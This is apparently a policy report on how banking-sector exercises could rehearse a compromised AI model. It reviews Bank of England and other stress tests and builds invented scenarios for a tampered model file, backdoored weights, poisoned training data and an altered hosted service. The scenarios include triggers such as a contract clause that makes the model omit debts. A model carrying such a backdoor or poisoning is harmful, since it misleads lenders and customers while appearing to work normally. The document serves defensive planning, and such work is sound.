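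After an incident, investigators can give the replacement model the full input that caused the strange behaviour, in a test environment where it can't do damage. If it behaves the same way, the two models may share a backdoor, or the input may contain a malicious instruction that both follow. Normal behaviour doesn't prove the replacement is clean, because the same poison can be much weaker in one model than in another, so investigators should repeat the test many times.

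## What do sector exercises test today?

Most sector exercises rehearse responses to a service outage or an attack that somebody has already discovered. They give organisations much more practice at containing and recovering from disruption than at noticing that a model has started giving bad answers. UK finance illustrates this well because the Bank of England publishes both the assumptions behind its tests and their findings.

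### What can each kind of test reveal?

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, people talk through what they would do as a fictional crisis unfolds. In a live simulation, they carry out parts of the response using their real crisis teams and contact lists. In a technical attack test, specialists try to break into an organisation's real systems with its permission. In a supervisory stress test, firms work out how a severe event would affect them, and the regulator studies the combined effect.

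Suppose several banks use an AI agent that has a backdoor. Each kind of test could expose a different weakness:

| Kind of test | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Nobody knows who may switch the agent off | Whether the off switch works |
| Live simulation | The supplier's emergency contact doesn't answer at night | Whether staff would have noticed the problem without a script |
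| Technical attack test | The bank's monitoring ignores strange commands from the agent | What other banks would do |
| Supervisory stress test | Payments would pile up if 20 banks switched the agent off together | Whether each bank's own estimates are right |

The UK uses all of these. CBEST is the technical kind, which the Bank of England (2024) describes as threat-led penetration testing. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts these live attacks with the American preference for tabletops, and quotes the UK regulators' 2025 finding that firms still had gaps in their basic defences. A tabletop could easily miss those gaps, since participants tend to assume the basics work.

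The UK's live simulations are called SIMEX. FF News' *SIMEX 24* describes the 2024 exercise, which simulated an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole financial sector had to shut down and restart. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a partnership of firms and authorities, developed and ran it. The exercise was a good test of how the sector coordinates in an emergency, but it didn't test whether firms could detect one, because the failure was impossible to miss.

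The Bank of England's *Stress testing* separates financial stress tests, which check whether institutions could survive something like a financial crisis, from cyber and operational stress tests, which look at the effects of a disruption. The cyber and operational tests are the relevant ones for a compromised model.

### The Bank of England's tests of 2022 and 2024

The 2022 test came closest to simulating a system that keeps running but produces wrong results. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a fictional attacker who, with an insider's help, changed payee details at two firms to redirect retail payments. One aim was to explore how quickly firms could identify the kind of disruption they faced. But in the scenario the attack had already been detected and confirmed, and the test left out the controls meant to detect one. It could therefore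 show how firms diagnosed a known problem, but not how long they would have taken to notice it.

The firms also needed clean data, meaning a correct record of who should be paid, before they could reroute payments or restore the service. Breeden and Mackinnon expect much of that data to come from financial market infrastructures, which run shared systems for payments and trading.

The 2024 test moved to wholesale markets, where financial institutions deal with each other. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) reports that firms worked through three versions of an attack on settlement, the step in which the buyer gets the asset and the seller gets the money. In the first version the attack was only suspected, in the second it was confirmed, and in the third it lasted longer. All three put the accuracy of the transaction data in doubt.

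The firms were good at modelling the scenario and planning their own recovery, but most were less good at seeing how their decisions could destabilise the financial system. Some chose to process no transactions during the disruption, because this would make the records easier to sort out afterwards. That is sensible for one firm, but if many do it, customers don't get money they were counting on and may have to sell assets quickly to raise cash.

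Others thought they had to stop because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires them to treat customers fairly, which seemed to rule out putting urgent payments first. The FCA answered that processing payments rigidly in order, without considering the wider effects, was more likely to break the rule. It is useful for a bank to discover such a misunderstanding in an exercise rather than during a real attack.

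The hardest decision was whether to disconnect. A firm that cuts its link to a compromised system protects itself and others, but it may also cut off the manual workarounds that would have kept the most important payments moving. Participants also acknowledged that waiting for a third party to confirm it was safe to reconnect could prolong the disruption beyond what the authorities are willing to tolerate.

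The European Central Bank used a similar starting point in its 2024 cyber stress test. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the scenario was that all preventive measures had failed and an attack had damaged the databases of every bank's core systems. The banks then showed how they would respond and recover.

### The 2026 test

The Bank of England has since renamed its cyber stress tests to cover operational resilience more broadly. It launched the current test, CORST26, in April 2026, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. The scenario is a disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties, and the Bank aligned it with SIMEX26, this year's market-wide simulation. The test runs throughout 2026, and the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027.

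Participation is voluntary, and the Bank invites systemically important firms in rotation. It also plans to bring in institutions it doesn't regulate, as observers and advisers. A test about AI could include model developers in those roles.

### Which assumptions fail when the model still answers?

In a test based on a cloud outage, it is reasonable to assume that everyone knows when the trouble started, which service failed and when it is working again. With a compromised model, all three may be unknown.

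The first difficulty is measuring the harm. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, expects firms to be able to complete payments by the end of the day they are due. That limit is sensible for an outage, but it doesn't measure fraud. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen 10,000 payments a day for fraud, and a backdoor makes the model approve anything sent to one company. If a thief uses that company to collect stolen money, the bank still meets the limit, because all 10,000 payments go through on time.

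Clean data is also harder to get after a model is compromised. If someone alters a payment record, the bank can compare it with the record held by the other bank or the payment system. When a model wrongly rejects a loan or clears a suspicious payment, there is usually no second record of what it should have decided. The bank has to make the decision again, using staff or another model it trusts.

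Workarounds may still depend on the compromised model, because the staff who take over from it might use an AI assistant that runs on the same model. Reconnecting is also a problem, because nobody can yet certify that a repaired model is free of backdoors. The 2024 participants worried about waiting too long for assurance, but a bank with a compromised model might never get it and would have to decide how much risk to accept.

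Still, much of the existing practice carries over. The suspected attack in the 2024 test is a good model for the hours when a bank has seen odd answers and can't explain them. Whatever the cause, banks also need to know which work to do first, whom to call and what to tell customers.

An outage test covers the later part of a compromise, after banks have decided that a model is unsafe and switched it off. They then face much the same problem as in CORST26. Mackinnon and Benjamin note that an incident affecting the accuracy of data will probably also affect the availability of the service. According to a summary by UK Finance, the banking trade association, the Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. The outage test leaves out the time before the shutdown, when each bank has to decide whether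 its evidence justifies one.

### Were the regulators waiting too long?

MoneyAge's *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’* reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee warned that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury weren't doing enough about AI in finance. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would put them under direct oversight.

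Tom Mutton of the Bank told the committee at an October 2025 hearing about a survey in which only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

Sarah Breeden, by then a deputy governor, rejected the charge of "wait and see" in the Bank of England's reply of 1 April. The Bank had been monitoring AI through surveys and meetings with firms, and its existing rules already applied to AI. Breeden also argued that firms weren't yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though this could change quickly. The letter described three kinds of testing:

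- The Bank was analysing scenarios for how investment in AI and its adoption might affect the economy and financial markets.
- With authorities in other countries, it was working on simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when they might "herd", meaning that they all buy or sell together.
- It was working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests of the financial sector.

Herding could greatly worsen a market fall. If many agents react to a price drop by selling, the price drops further and sets off more sales. The simulations could also test whether giving the agents different goals would prevent this. They might help in studying a compromised model too, since a backdoor could make many agents sell on the same day. But the simulations wouldn't show whether anyone would trace the selling to the model.

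Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, as saying that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent". She was harsher about the Treasury, whose powers over critical third parties were "sitting unused". The Treasury minister Lucy Rigby said the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026. The four designations since then partly address Hillier's complaint, but they don't cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

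The committee had asked for tests that firms would take part in, but the first two items on the Bank's list are research that the Bank can do largely without them. The third is closer to the request but seems to have moved slowly. In April the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its tests, and in July it was still considering them, including for CBEST, according to UK Finance's summary of that month's report.

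The time a test takes also supports the committee's position. CORST26 will take more than a year from launch to published findings. If the Bank waits to start a test until AI clearly poses a systemic risk, the results could arrive a year too late. Most of the firms that completed this year's UK survey had already deployed agents. The best argument for waiting is that a test designed too early might address the wrong problem, but a small discussion exercise could easily be repeated.

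Neither side in this exchange specifically asked for a test with a tampered model. The committee was mainly worried about market shocks, and the two AI scenarios CMORG had published for firms' own tests were about attackers using AI as a tool. Financial authorities knew about the risk, however. In September 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) warned that poisoned data could create hidden vulnerabilities for attackers to exploit later.

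### Has any sector rehearsed a tampered model?

There is no clear public example from 2025 or 2026 of a sector exercise in which players faced a backdoored or poisoned model. The closest was probably an exercise that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, prepared for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In the scenario, many companies used the same open-source model to summarise emails and search documents. Attackers exploited a vulnerability in the model to steal confidential information from several of them, including a fictional financial firm.

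The scenario shows how one supplier's weakness can reach many customers, but players had plenty of signs that something was wrong. ANSSI's notes for the organisers include an alert from several cyber authorities, blackmail and the publication of stolen data. One company also had a production incident that affected a critical activity.

Other recent exercises gave AI a different role or concentrated on other threats:

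- **Quantum Dawn VIII, November 2025.** About 1,000 people, from over 100 financial institutions and many public bodies, dealt with a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an infrastructure outage and a cyberattack. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2026), from the American securities industry's association, mentions AI as a tool for attackers and defenders.
- **Three government tabletops, published in July 2026.** Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet members. Criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks, so the central problem was misuse of the model.
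- **Cyber Europe, June 2026.** Around 5,000 experts responded to attacks on rail and maritime networks, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks*.

These examples come from finance, transport and government, so hospitals or energy companies may have rehearsed something closer to the compromise of a shared AI model. Organisations also run private exercises and often keep the scenarios confidential.

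Two US tabletop exercises in 2024 covered attacks on AI systems themselves. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the first, a four-hour session in June with more than 50 AI experts. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, and security companies such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second included critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI and tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents.

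The finance industry's own tabletop exercise that autumn instead simulated an attack that used deepfakes and trading algorithms to destroy public confidence in the sector. FS-ISAC (2024), through which financial firms share information about threats, invited its members to take part.

CISA's exercises put AI developers and their customers in the same discussion, which a bank's internal exercise can't do. But in *Thoughts*, a generally favourable commentary on CISA's tabletop, Lucas argues that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to discuss usefully, and suggests working out which facts each party lacks. If a hosted model is altered, for example, a hospital needs to know which of its requests went to the altered copy, and the provider needs the hospital's examples of strange answers. An exercise could test whether the two can exchange those facts on the same day, and whether their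 contracts and privacy rules allow it.

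## How is each compromise written into an exercise?

A planner who wants to rehearse a tampered model has no public example to copy and must write the scenario from scratch. The planner can see how the four vectors differ by putting the same fictional sector through each one and changing only the point of tampering.

The sector has 60 banks, and 30 of them use the same model, called Larch, to review loan documents. Larch reads payslips, accounts and contracts and writes a summary, which a loan officer uses to approve or refuse the loan. The rest of the setting is also invented:

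- Of the 30 Larch banks, 18 run a downloaded copy and 12 use the same hosting provider.
- Another 20 banks use Alder, a model from a different developer, for the same task. The last 10 rely on staff alone.
- Each bank receives 200 applications every working day. Without its model, a bank's staff can review only 80 of them, so 120 more pile up each day.

The backlog gives players a reason to keep the model running. If all 30 Larch banks switched it off for three working days, 10,800 applications would be waiting. Without a consequence like this, players would learn to shut everything down at the first doubt.

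### What planners can take from existing guidance

In *Effective steps to cyber exercise creation*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises planners to choose the objectives first, then decide how to measure performance, and only then write the scenario and its injects. Each inject needs a purpose and an action it should prompt.

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) allows two to eight hours for a tabletop exercise and several hours to several days for a functional exercise, a kind of live simulation. In a functional exercise, controllers send the injects, and simulators play the organisations that aren't taking part.

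The NIST guide covers exercises within a single organisation. For a whole sector, planners can add the G7's *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020), which also covers exercises that several financial organisations run together. CISA (2024) offers a ready-made tabletop package about a compromised supplier, and it has also published the scenario from its first AI exercise. Planners still need to decide what a tampered model would look like to the players.

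In all four variants, the first inject arrives on Monday 8 March 2027. Every date, time and result in them is invented.

### The file variant: alarms and stolen passwords

An attacker uses a stolen password to replace Larch's official file on the model hub. The new file runs malicious code when it loads, and six of the 18 banks with their own copies load it.

| Invented date, 2027 | What happens | Who knows |
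|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March, 18:00 | The attacker replaces the file | Controllers |
| Friday 5 March | Six banks load it, and the code copies passwords and keys from their servers | Controllers |
| Monday 8 March, 08:10 | **First inject:** an alarm shows a Larch server sending data to an unknown address | The security team at one bank |
| Monday, 09:00 | Somebody abroad logs in to a second bank's loan database with a valid account | The second bank's security team |
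| Tuesday 9 March, 10:00 | The attacker logs in again wherever a bank deleted the file but kept its old passwords | Those banks |
| Thursday 11 March | The developer confirms the replacement and publishes the clean file's hash | Everyone |

Controllers need more detail than this to run the exercise. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's guidance on exercises, sets out what each entry in their list of events should contain. The entry for the first inject could look like this:

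| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number and type | 1, inject |
| Scenario time | Monday 8 March 2027, 08:10 |
| Sent by | Simulated monitoring system, by email |
| Sent to | Duty analyst at Bank 7 |
| Message | The Larch server has sent 2 gigabytes to an address it has never contacted before |
| Expected response | Isolate the server, preserve its logs and warn the other banks |
| Objective | Contain the theft within two hours |
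| Notes | Record who authorised the isolation, and when |

The US guidance also recommends contingency injects, which controllers use only if players miss an expected action. If Bank 7 hasn't warned the others by 13:00, a journalist could call another bank to ask about the theft.

Players can examine network logs, login records, the file's hash and a list of everything the server could reach. Larch's summaries are normal, so a team that spends the morning testing them will find nothing wrong. The other 24 Larch banks have to confirm that they haven't loaded the bad file. Those with their own copies can do this in minutes if they recorded the hash of the file they approved, but the 12 hosted banks have to ask their provider.

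The main decision is how much to disconnect. Disconnecting only the Larch server may leave the attacker inside the loan database, but disconnecting the database stops all lending. A bank can return to service once it has rebuilt the server, replaced every exposed credential, checked how anyone used those credentials since Friday, and loaded a file with the confirmed hash.

This variant is the best test of containment, and it works well as a functional exercise because staff can practise most of the steps. The FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* reports that firms that tested both on live systems and in a sandbox (a controlled copy of those systems) found firewall dependencies they might otherwise have discovered only in a real incident. A bank that only discusses disconnecting its server could easily miss another service that depends on the same connection.

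### The weights variant: a disputed warning

An outside researcher claims that Larch leaves a debt out of its summary when a contract contains a particular clause. The developer disagrees. If the claim is true, an insider altered the weights before the developer signed the release, so every hash and signature is correct.

| Invented date, 2027 | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | The developer publishes release 4, which all 30 banks adopt by the end of February | Everyone, though only controllers know whether it is safe |
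| Monday 8 March, 09:00 | **First inject:** the researcher's warning arrives with six example documents | The duty officer of the banks' information-sharing group |
| Monday, 11:00 | The developer replies that it can't reproduce the fault and that the researcher used a compressed copy | Anyone who has asked the developer |
| Monday, 14:00 | One bank finds a missing debt in 2 of 20 documents with the clause, and another finds none in 20 | Those two banks, unless they share the results |
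| Monday, 17:00 | The regulator asks whether each bank will use Larch on Tuesday | Executives at the 30 banks |
| Wednesday 10 March | Results arrive from a joint test, if the banks have organised one | Banks in the test |
| Friday 12 March | Play ends with the developer still disputing the warning | Everyone |

The duty officer has to decide straight away whether to forward an unverified accusation. Forwarding it could cause 30 unnecessary shutdowns, but holding it back could leave the banks exposed.

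The two results at 14:00 don't contradict each other. If Larch misses the debt in one document in ten, a bank that tries 20 documents has a 12% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9^20). The bank that found two missing debts hasn't proved that the clause caused the omissions, because Larch might make the same mistake on any poorly scanned contract.

The banks could settle this by testing the same documents with and without the clause. If each of the 30 banks tested 20 pairs, they would have 600 pairs. Controllers prepare two sets of results. If the warning is true, debts are missing from about 60 documents with the clause and six without it. If the warning is false, debts are missing from about 60 documents in both versions. Players see these results only if they ask for this test.

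At 17:00 on Monday, each bank has to decide without the results whether to suspend Larch, restrict it or keep using it. A reasonable middle course might be to let Larch summarise the documents while staff check the debts on large loans themselves.

The planner can estimate the harm from keeping Larch running and from suspending it. Suppose 2% of applications contain the clause and Larch misses the debt in a tenth of those. The 30 banks would then get 12 wrong summaries a day in total, while suspending Larch would delay 3,600 applications a day. Suspension looks excessive if the players ignore who might be sending those 12 applications. If all 12 were fraudulent applications for £500,000 business loans, the banks could lose £6 million a day.

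A bank that only counted wrong summaries would miss this. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025), the UK regulators found that the most mature firms consider the value and volume of disruption as well as its duration.

Banks should decide before the exercise when they would suspend a model. In the three European tabletops on AI misuse, Shamir and colleagues found that players without agreed triggers spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. A bank might decide to restrict a model when two independent teams reproduce a harmful fault, and to suspend it if staff can't reliably catch the errors. A rule like this won't fit every case, but it gives participants a starting point for the 17:00 meeting.

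Nobody can prove that the model has no backdoor, so that proof can't be the condition for returning to service. A bank could instead go back to release 3, repeat the paired test on it and keep manual checks for large loans. A named executive would then accept the remaining risk in writing. Because staff must decide without proof, the backdoor variant is the best test of decisions under uncertainty, and it needs only a tabletop exercise for senior staff.

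### The data variant: the same errors in different models

Two developers have trained on the same poisoned examples, so both Larch and Alder overstate the incomes of some self-employed applicants. At first, each bank sees only a few mistakes of its own.

| Invented date | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An attacker adds false examples to a public collection of loan documents | Controllers |
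| During 2026 | Both developers train on the collection, and 50 banks adopt the resulting models | Controllers |
| Monday 8 March 2027, 10:00 | **First inject:** a monthly check finds nine wrong incomes in 300 files, eight of them too high | Lending-quality managers at three Larch banks and two Alder banks, who each see only their own report |
| Monday 15 March | Both developers say that no other customer has reported the problem | Banks that have asked |
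| Monday 22 March | The developers list their outside training data, if the regulator or several banks ask together | Whoever asked |
| Monday 5 April | The developers estimate that retraining will take ten weeks | All 50 banks |

One bank's report is weak evidence. If ordinary errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that at least eight of nine are too high is about 2%, so about one in 50 banks with nine ordinary errors each would get such a report by chance. If the five banks compare their reports, they find that 40 of 45 errors are too high. The chance that at least 40 of 45 ordinary errors would be too high is about one in 25 million.

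The combined result shows that something is pushing the errors in one direction, but not that anyone is doing it on purpose. For example, a new tax form could cause both models to make errors in the same direction. Players can check for this by running older documents through the models and by asking the 10 banks that use only staff whether their errors lean the same way.

The main decision is whether to treat the reports as one incident and, if so, who should lead the response. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025) describes formal or voluntary arrangements for financial firms, authorities and suppliers to respond together. The exercise can show whether a pattern of small errors would trigger the sector's own arrangement, or only a service failure would.

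Players also have to reconsider their backup plans. A bank that switches from Larch to Alder gets the same fault, but may not learn this until someone compares reports across the two groups of customers. This makes the data variant the best one for practising how to trace common dependencies.

During the ten weeks of retraining, banks could take incomes directly from tax records and use the models for everything else. They could return to normal when a retrained model no longer leans towards high incomes on a fresh set of old and new documents. Each bank's sample would be too small to show this reliably, so the banks would need to combine their results here too.

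A four-week story is best told in turns, with a jump in the date between them. Shamir and colleagues used two turns, and the second introduced a new model that changed what the players could do. In this exercise, each turn could begin with the evidence players requested in the previous one.

### The hosted variant: complaints and no confirmed fault

An intruder at the hosting provider sends 5% of the 12 banks' requests to an altered service. This service ignores evidence that an applicant has repaid earlier loans, so the banks wrongly refuse some customers.

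| Invented date, 2027 | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 22:00 | The intruder makes the change | Controllers |
| Monday 8 March, 09:30 | **First inject:** a bank has received 14 complaints about refused loans in a week, instead of the usual four | The bank's complaints manager |
| Monday, 11:00 | The provider's status page reports normal service | Any bank that looks |
| Tuesday 9 March, 15:00 | The provider says it is looking into reports of lower quality | The 12 banks |
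| Wednesday 10 March, 18:00 | The provider says it has restored the service but gives no cause | The 12 banks |
| Friday 12 March | The provider lists 500 affected requests, when there were really 720 | The 12 banks see the list, and controllers know the true number |

When customers complain about refused loans, the complaints manager may not suspect the model, because a new lending policy or a careless loan officer is a more obvious explanation. The exercise therefore also tests whether complaints reach the people who look after the model.

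Players can use their saved prompts and answers, and they can send test documents through their own account. If 5% of requests are affected, a bank needs 59 tests for a 95% chance of getting at least one altered answer. The bank can also ask one of the 18 banks with a downloaded copy of Larch to run the same documents. Many planners would forget this source of evidence, and the players might too.

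The main decision is whether to keep using the service while the provider hasn't confirmed a fault. A bank could have staff review only the refusals, which would protect customers without stopping every loan. That would be a good choice if the fault only causes refusals, but on Monday nobody knows whether it does.

Before returning to full service, the bank needs the provider to explain the cause, show that it has removed the intruder and identify the affected requests. The bank's own tests should also find no problems, and someone has to take charge of reviewing past answers. If the provider refuses to explain, the bank has to choose between leaving the provider and trusting a repair it can't check.

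The person playing the provider needs firm limits. A helpful facilitator will be tempted to answer every question, which would hide how much the banks depend on the provider. In the European tabletops, governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share. Here the provider could release a fact only when a bank asks for it specifically and its real contract entitles it to the answer, which would show players how much their contracts let them find out.

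### How does a silent compromise begin?

A model compromise has no natural opening event, because nobody notices anything for weeks or months. Each first inject above assumes that somebody has already noticed a sign, so the exercise skips detection, which may be the hardest part of the incident.

Grance and colleagues write that functional exercises often begin with a phone call saying that a response plan is now active. This opening works in the file variant, but in the other three the players should have to decide for themselves whether to activate the plan.

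To test whether loan officers notice errors, the banks could run a separate drill beforehand. The officers would work through fictional applications in a sandbox as part of their normal training, and a few of the summaries would contain planted errors. Controllers would record which errors the officers reported. No planted error should get into a real customer's file.

Eight planted errors at one bank would be too few to measure the reporting rate precisely. If staff reported two of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Thirty banks with eight errors each would give 240, enough for a useful average, although the average alone wouldn't show whether there were banks where nobody reported anything.

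A completely secret drill would go against the NCSC's advice to tell participants and colleagues when an exercise starts and ends. The banks could instead announce that planted errors may appear during a three-month period. Staff would be a little more careful than usual, but much less careful than during an exercise they know begins at nine o'clock on Monday.

### Players who know that something is coming

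Compressing months into a day makes participants unusually alert. They have cleared their diaries, their colleagues are in the same room, and they expect every message to matter. A team that traces a strange loan summary in 20 minutes might never have looked at it on a normal working day. Planners shouldn't present that time as a forecast for a real incident, because people are much more likely to recognise each sign in the exercise than at work.

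The NCSC also recommends that every exercise message begin with "EXERCISE-EXERCISE-EXERCISE", so that nobody mistakes it for a real one. But if controllers send messages only about important events, each one becomes a clue. Controllers can avoid this by mixing in routine messages, such as software updates, a complaint about a slow website or a supplier's change of address. Of 24 messages in a day, perhaps six would concern the model. Many more messages than that could overwhelm players, which Grance and colleagues warn against.

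CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) describes the setting of a tabletop exercise as informal and stress-free. That makes it easier for executives to admit they don't understand how the model works, but it also makes it easy to keep talking instead of deciding. The weights variant therefore needs a fixed deadline and a written decision from each bank.

### Who should know the truth?

As few people as possible should know whether the model has really been compromised. If a facilitator says "the model does have a backdoor", the players no longer face the hardest decision and move on to a recovery plan that they may already know well. The Bank of England's 2024 test included a version with an attack that was only suspected, so there is a precedent for leaving the cause open.

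The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* recommends a ground truth document, which fixes the facts of the scenario, and an adviser who keeps those facts consistent during play. Both are useful here, but the guidance lists all participants as recipients of the document. For a disputed compromise, players should get only the undisputed background, such as which banks use Larch. Only the adviser and a few controllers should see the rest.

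The facilitator can also run the exercise without knowing the cause. Players send their test requests to the adviser, who returns the results in writing after a realistic delay. This is slower and takes more preparation, but the facilitator can't give the cause away by looking worried.

Exercises usually have a rule against "fighting the scenario", meaning that players shouldn't argue that it is unrealistic. If applied too broadly, the rule would stop them from doubting the researcher or the provider, which is what they need to practise. The briefing could say that players must accept that each message arrived but don't have to believe its contents.

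Controllers also need a plan for early decisions. If a bank suspends Larch at 10:00, under the US guidance controllers would note the time and let play continue. Later injects have to make sense for a bank that is no longer using the model, so each variant needs some messages about the growing backlog.

### A branch in which the warning is false

If every warning in every exercise is true, players win by shutting the model down immediately. They may take that habit back to work, where most odd results come from bugs, bad scans or human error. Each variant therefore needs a second branch in which the warning has an innocent explanation.

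| Variant | Innocent explanation (invented) | How players can find it |
|---|---|---|
| File | A new backup service sent the data, and the foreign login came from an employee on a trip | Ask the IT department and call the employee |
| Weights | Larch misses debts on poor scans, with or without the clause | Test the same documents both ways |
| Data | A new tax form confuses both models | Run documents that use the old form |
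| Hosted | The bank's own scanner drops the last page of some applications | Compare the scans with the paper originals |

The planner can choose the branch at random and tell the players in advance that the warning may be false. Both branches should look identical until someone runs the check that tells them apart. Otherwise experienced players will learn to spot the false branch from its style.

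With enough participants, planners could run both branches at once in separate rooms. Both rooms have the same evidence on Monday afternoon, so the same decisions are good in both. A bank that suspends Larch after a credible warning hasn't necessarily made a mistake if the warning turns out to be false. It has made a mistake if it ignored its own threshold or kept the model off after the evidence showed that it wasn't compromised.

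### How to score the response

Planners need to choose the measures before the exercise begins, so observers know what to record. The NCSC suggests timing key tasks and assessing the quality of decisions, and warns that incomplete measures can lead to false lessons. For example, counting only wrongful shutdowns would favour a bank that never shuts anything down.

| Measure | How to record it | What to record with it |
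|---|---|---|
| Time to list affected uses | From the bank's first inject to a complete list of tasks, products and suppliers that depend on the model | Uses that the bank missed |
| Time to a decision on suspension | From the first inject to a written decision, including a decision to continue | Whether the bank followed its threshold |
| Wrongful shutdowns | Banks that suspended the model below their threshold or kept it off after the evidence cleared it | Applications delayed |
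| Wrongful continuations | Banks that carried on after reaching their threshold | Number and value of affected loans |
| Confidence at restart | The probability, written down before controllers reveal the truth, that the fault remains | Whether it does remain |

A quick list of uses can miss an important one. Suppose a bank uses Larch in five places, one of them inside a supplier's fraud-checking product. Finding four in an hour is worse than finding all five in three hours if the missing one approves payments. Firms in the FCA's group found that detailed maps of their staff, technology and third-party services helped them decide what to recover first, so a bank that does poorly here knows to improve its maps afterwards.

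The US guidance recommends objectives that are specific and have a time limit. An objective for this exercise might be: "By 17:00 on the first day, each bank lists every use of Larch from its own records, including uses inside suppliers' products." The deadline is only an example, and a sector would have to choose its own.

Confidence at restart can be scored with a simple formula:

score = (p − o)²

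Here p is the probability the bank gave that the fault remains, and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A bank that gives a 10% chance scores 0.81 if the fault remains and 0.01 if it has gone. A bank that gives 40% scores 0.36 or 0.16, respectively. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, which is appropriate because the bank is about to let the model read real applications again.

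One exercise can't show whose confidence is well founded. If the fault is gone, the most optimistic bank gets the best score, even if it ran no tests. The scores become informative only over several exercises with a mix of true and false warnings. Planners should also vary the order of the four variants, because teams that have already played three will probably do better on the fourth, whichever it is.
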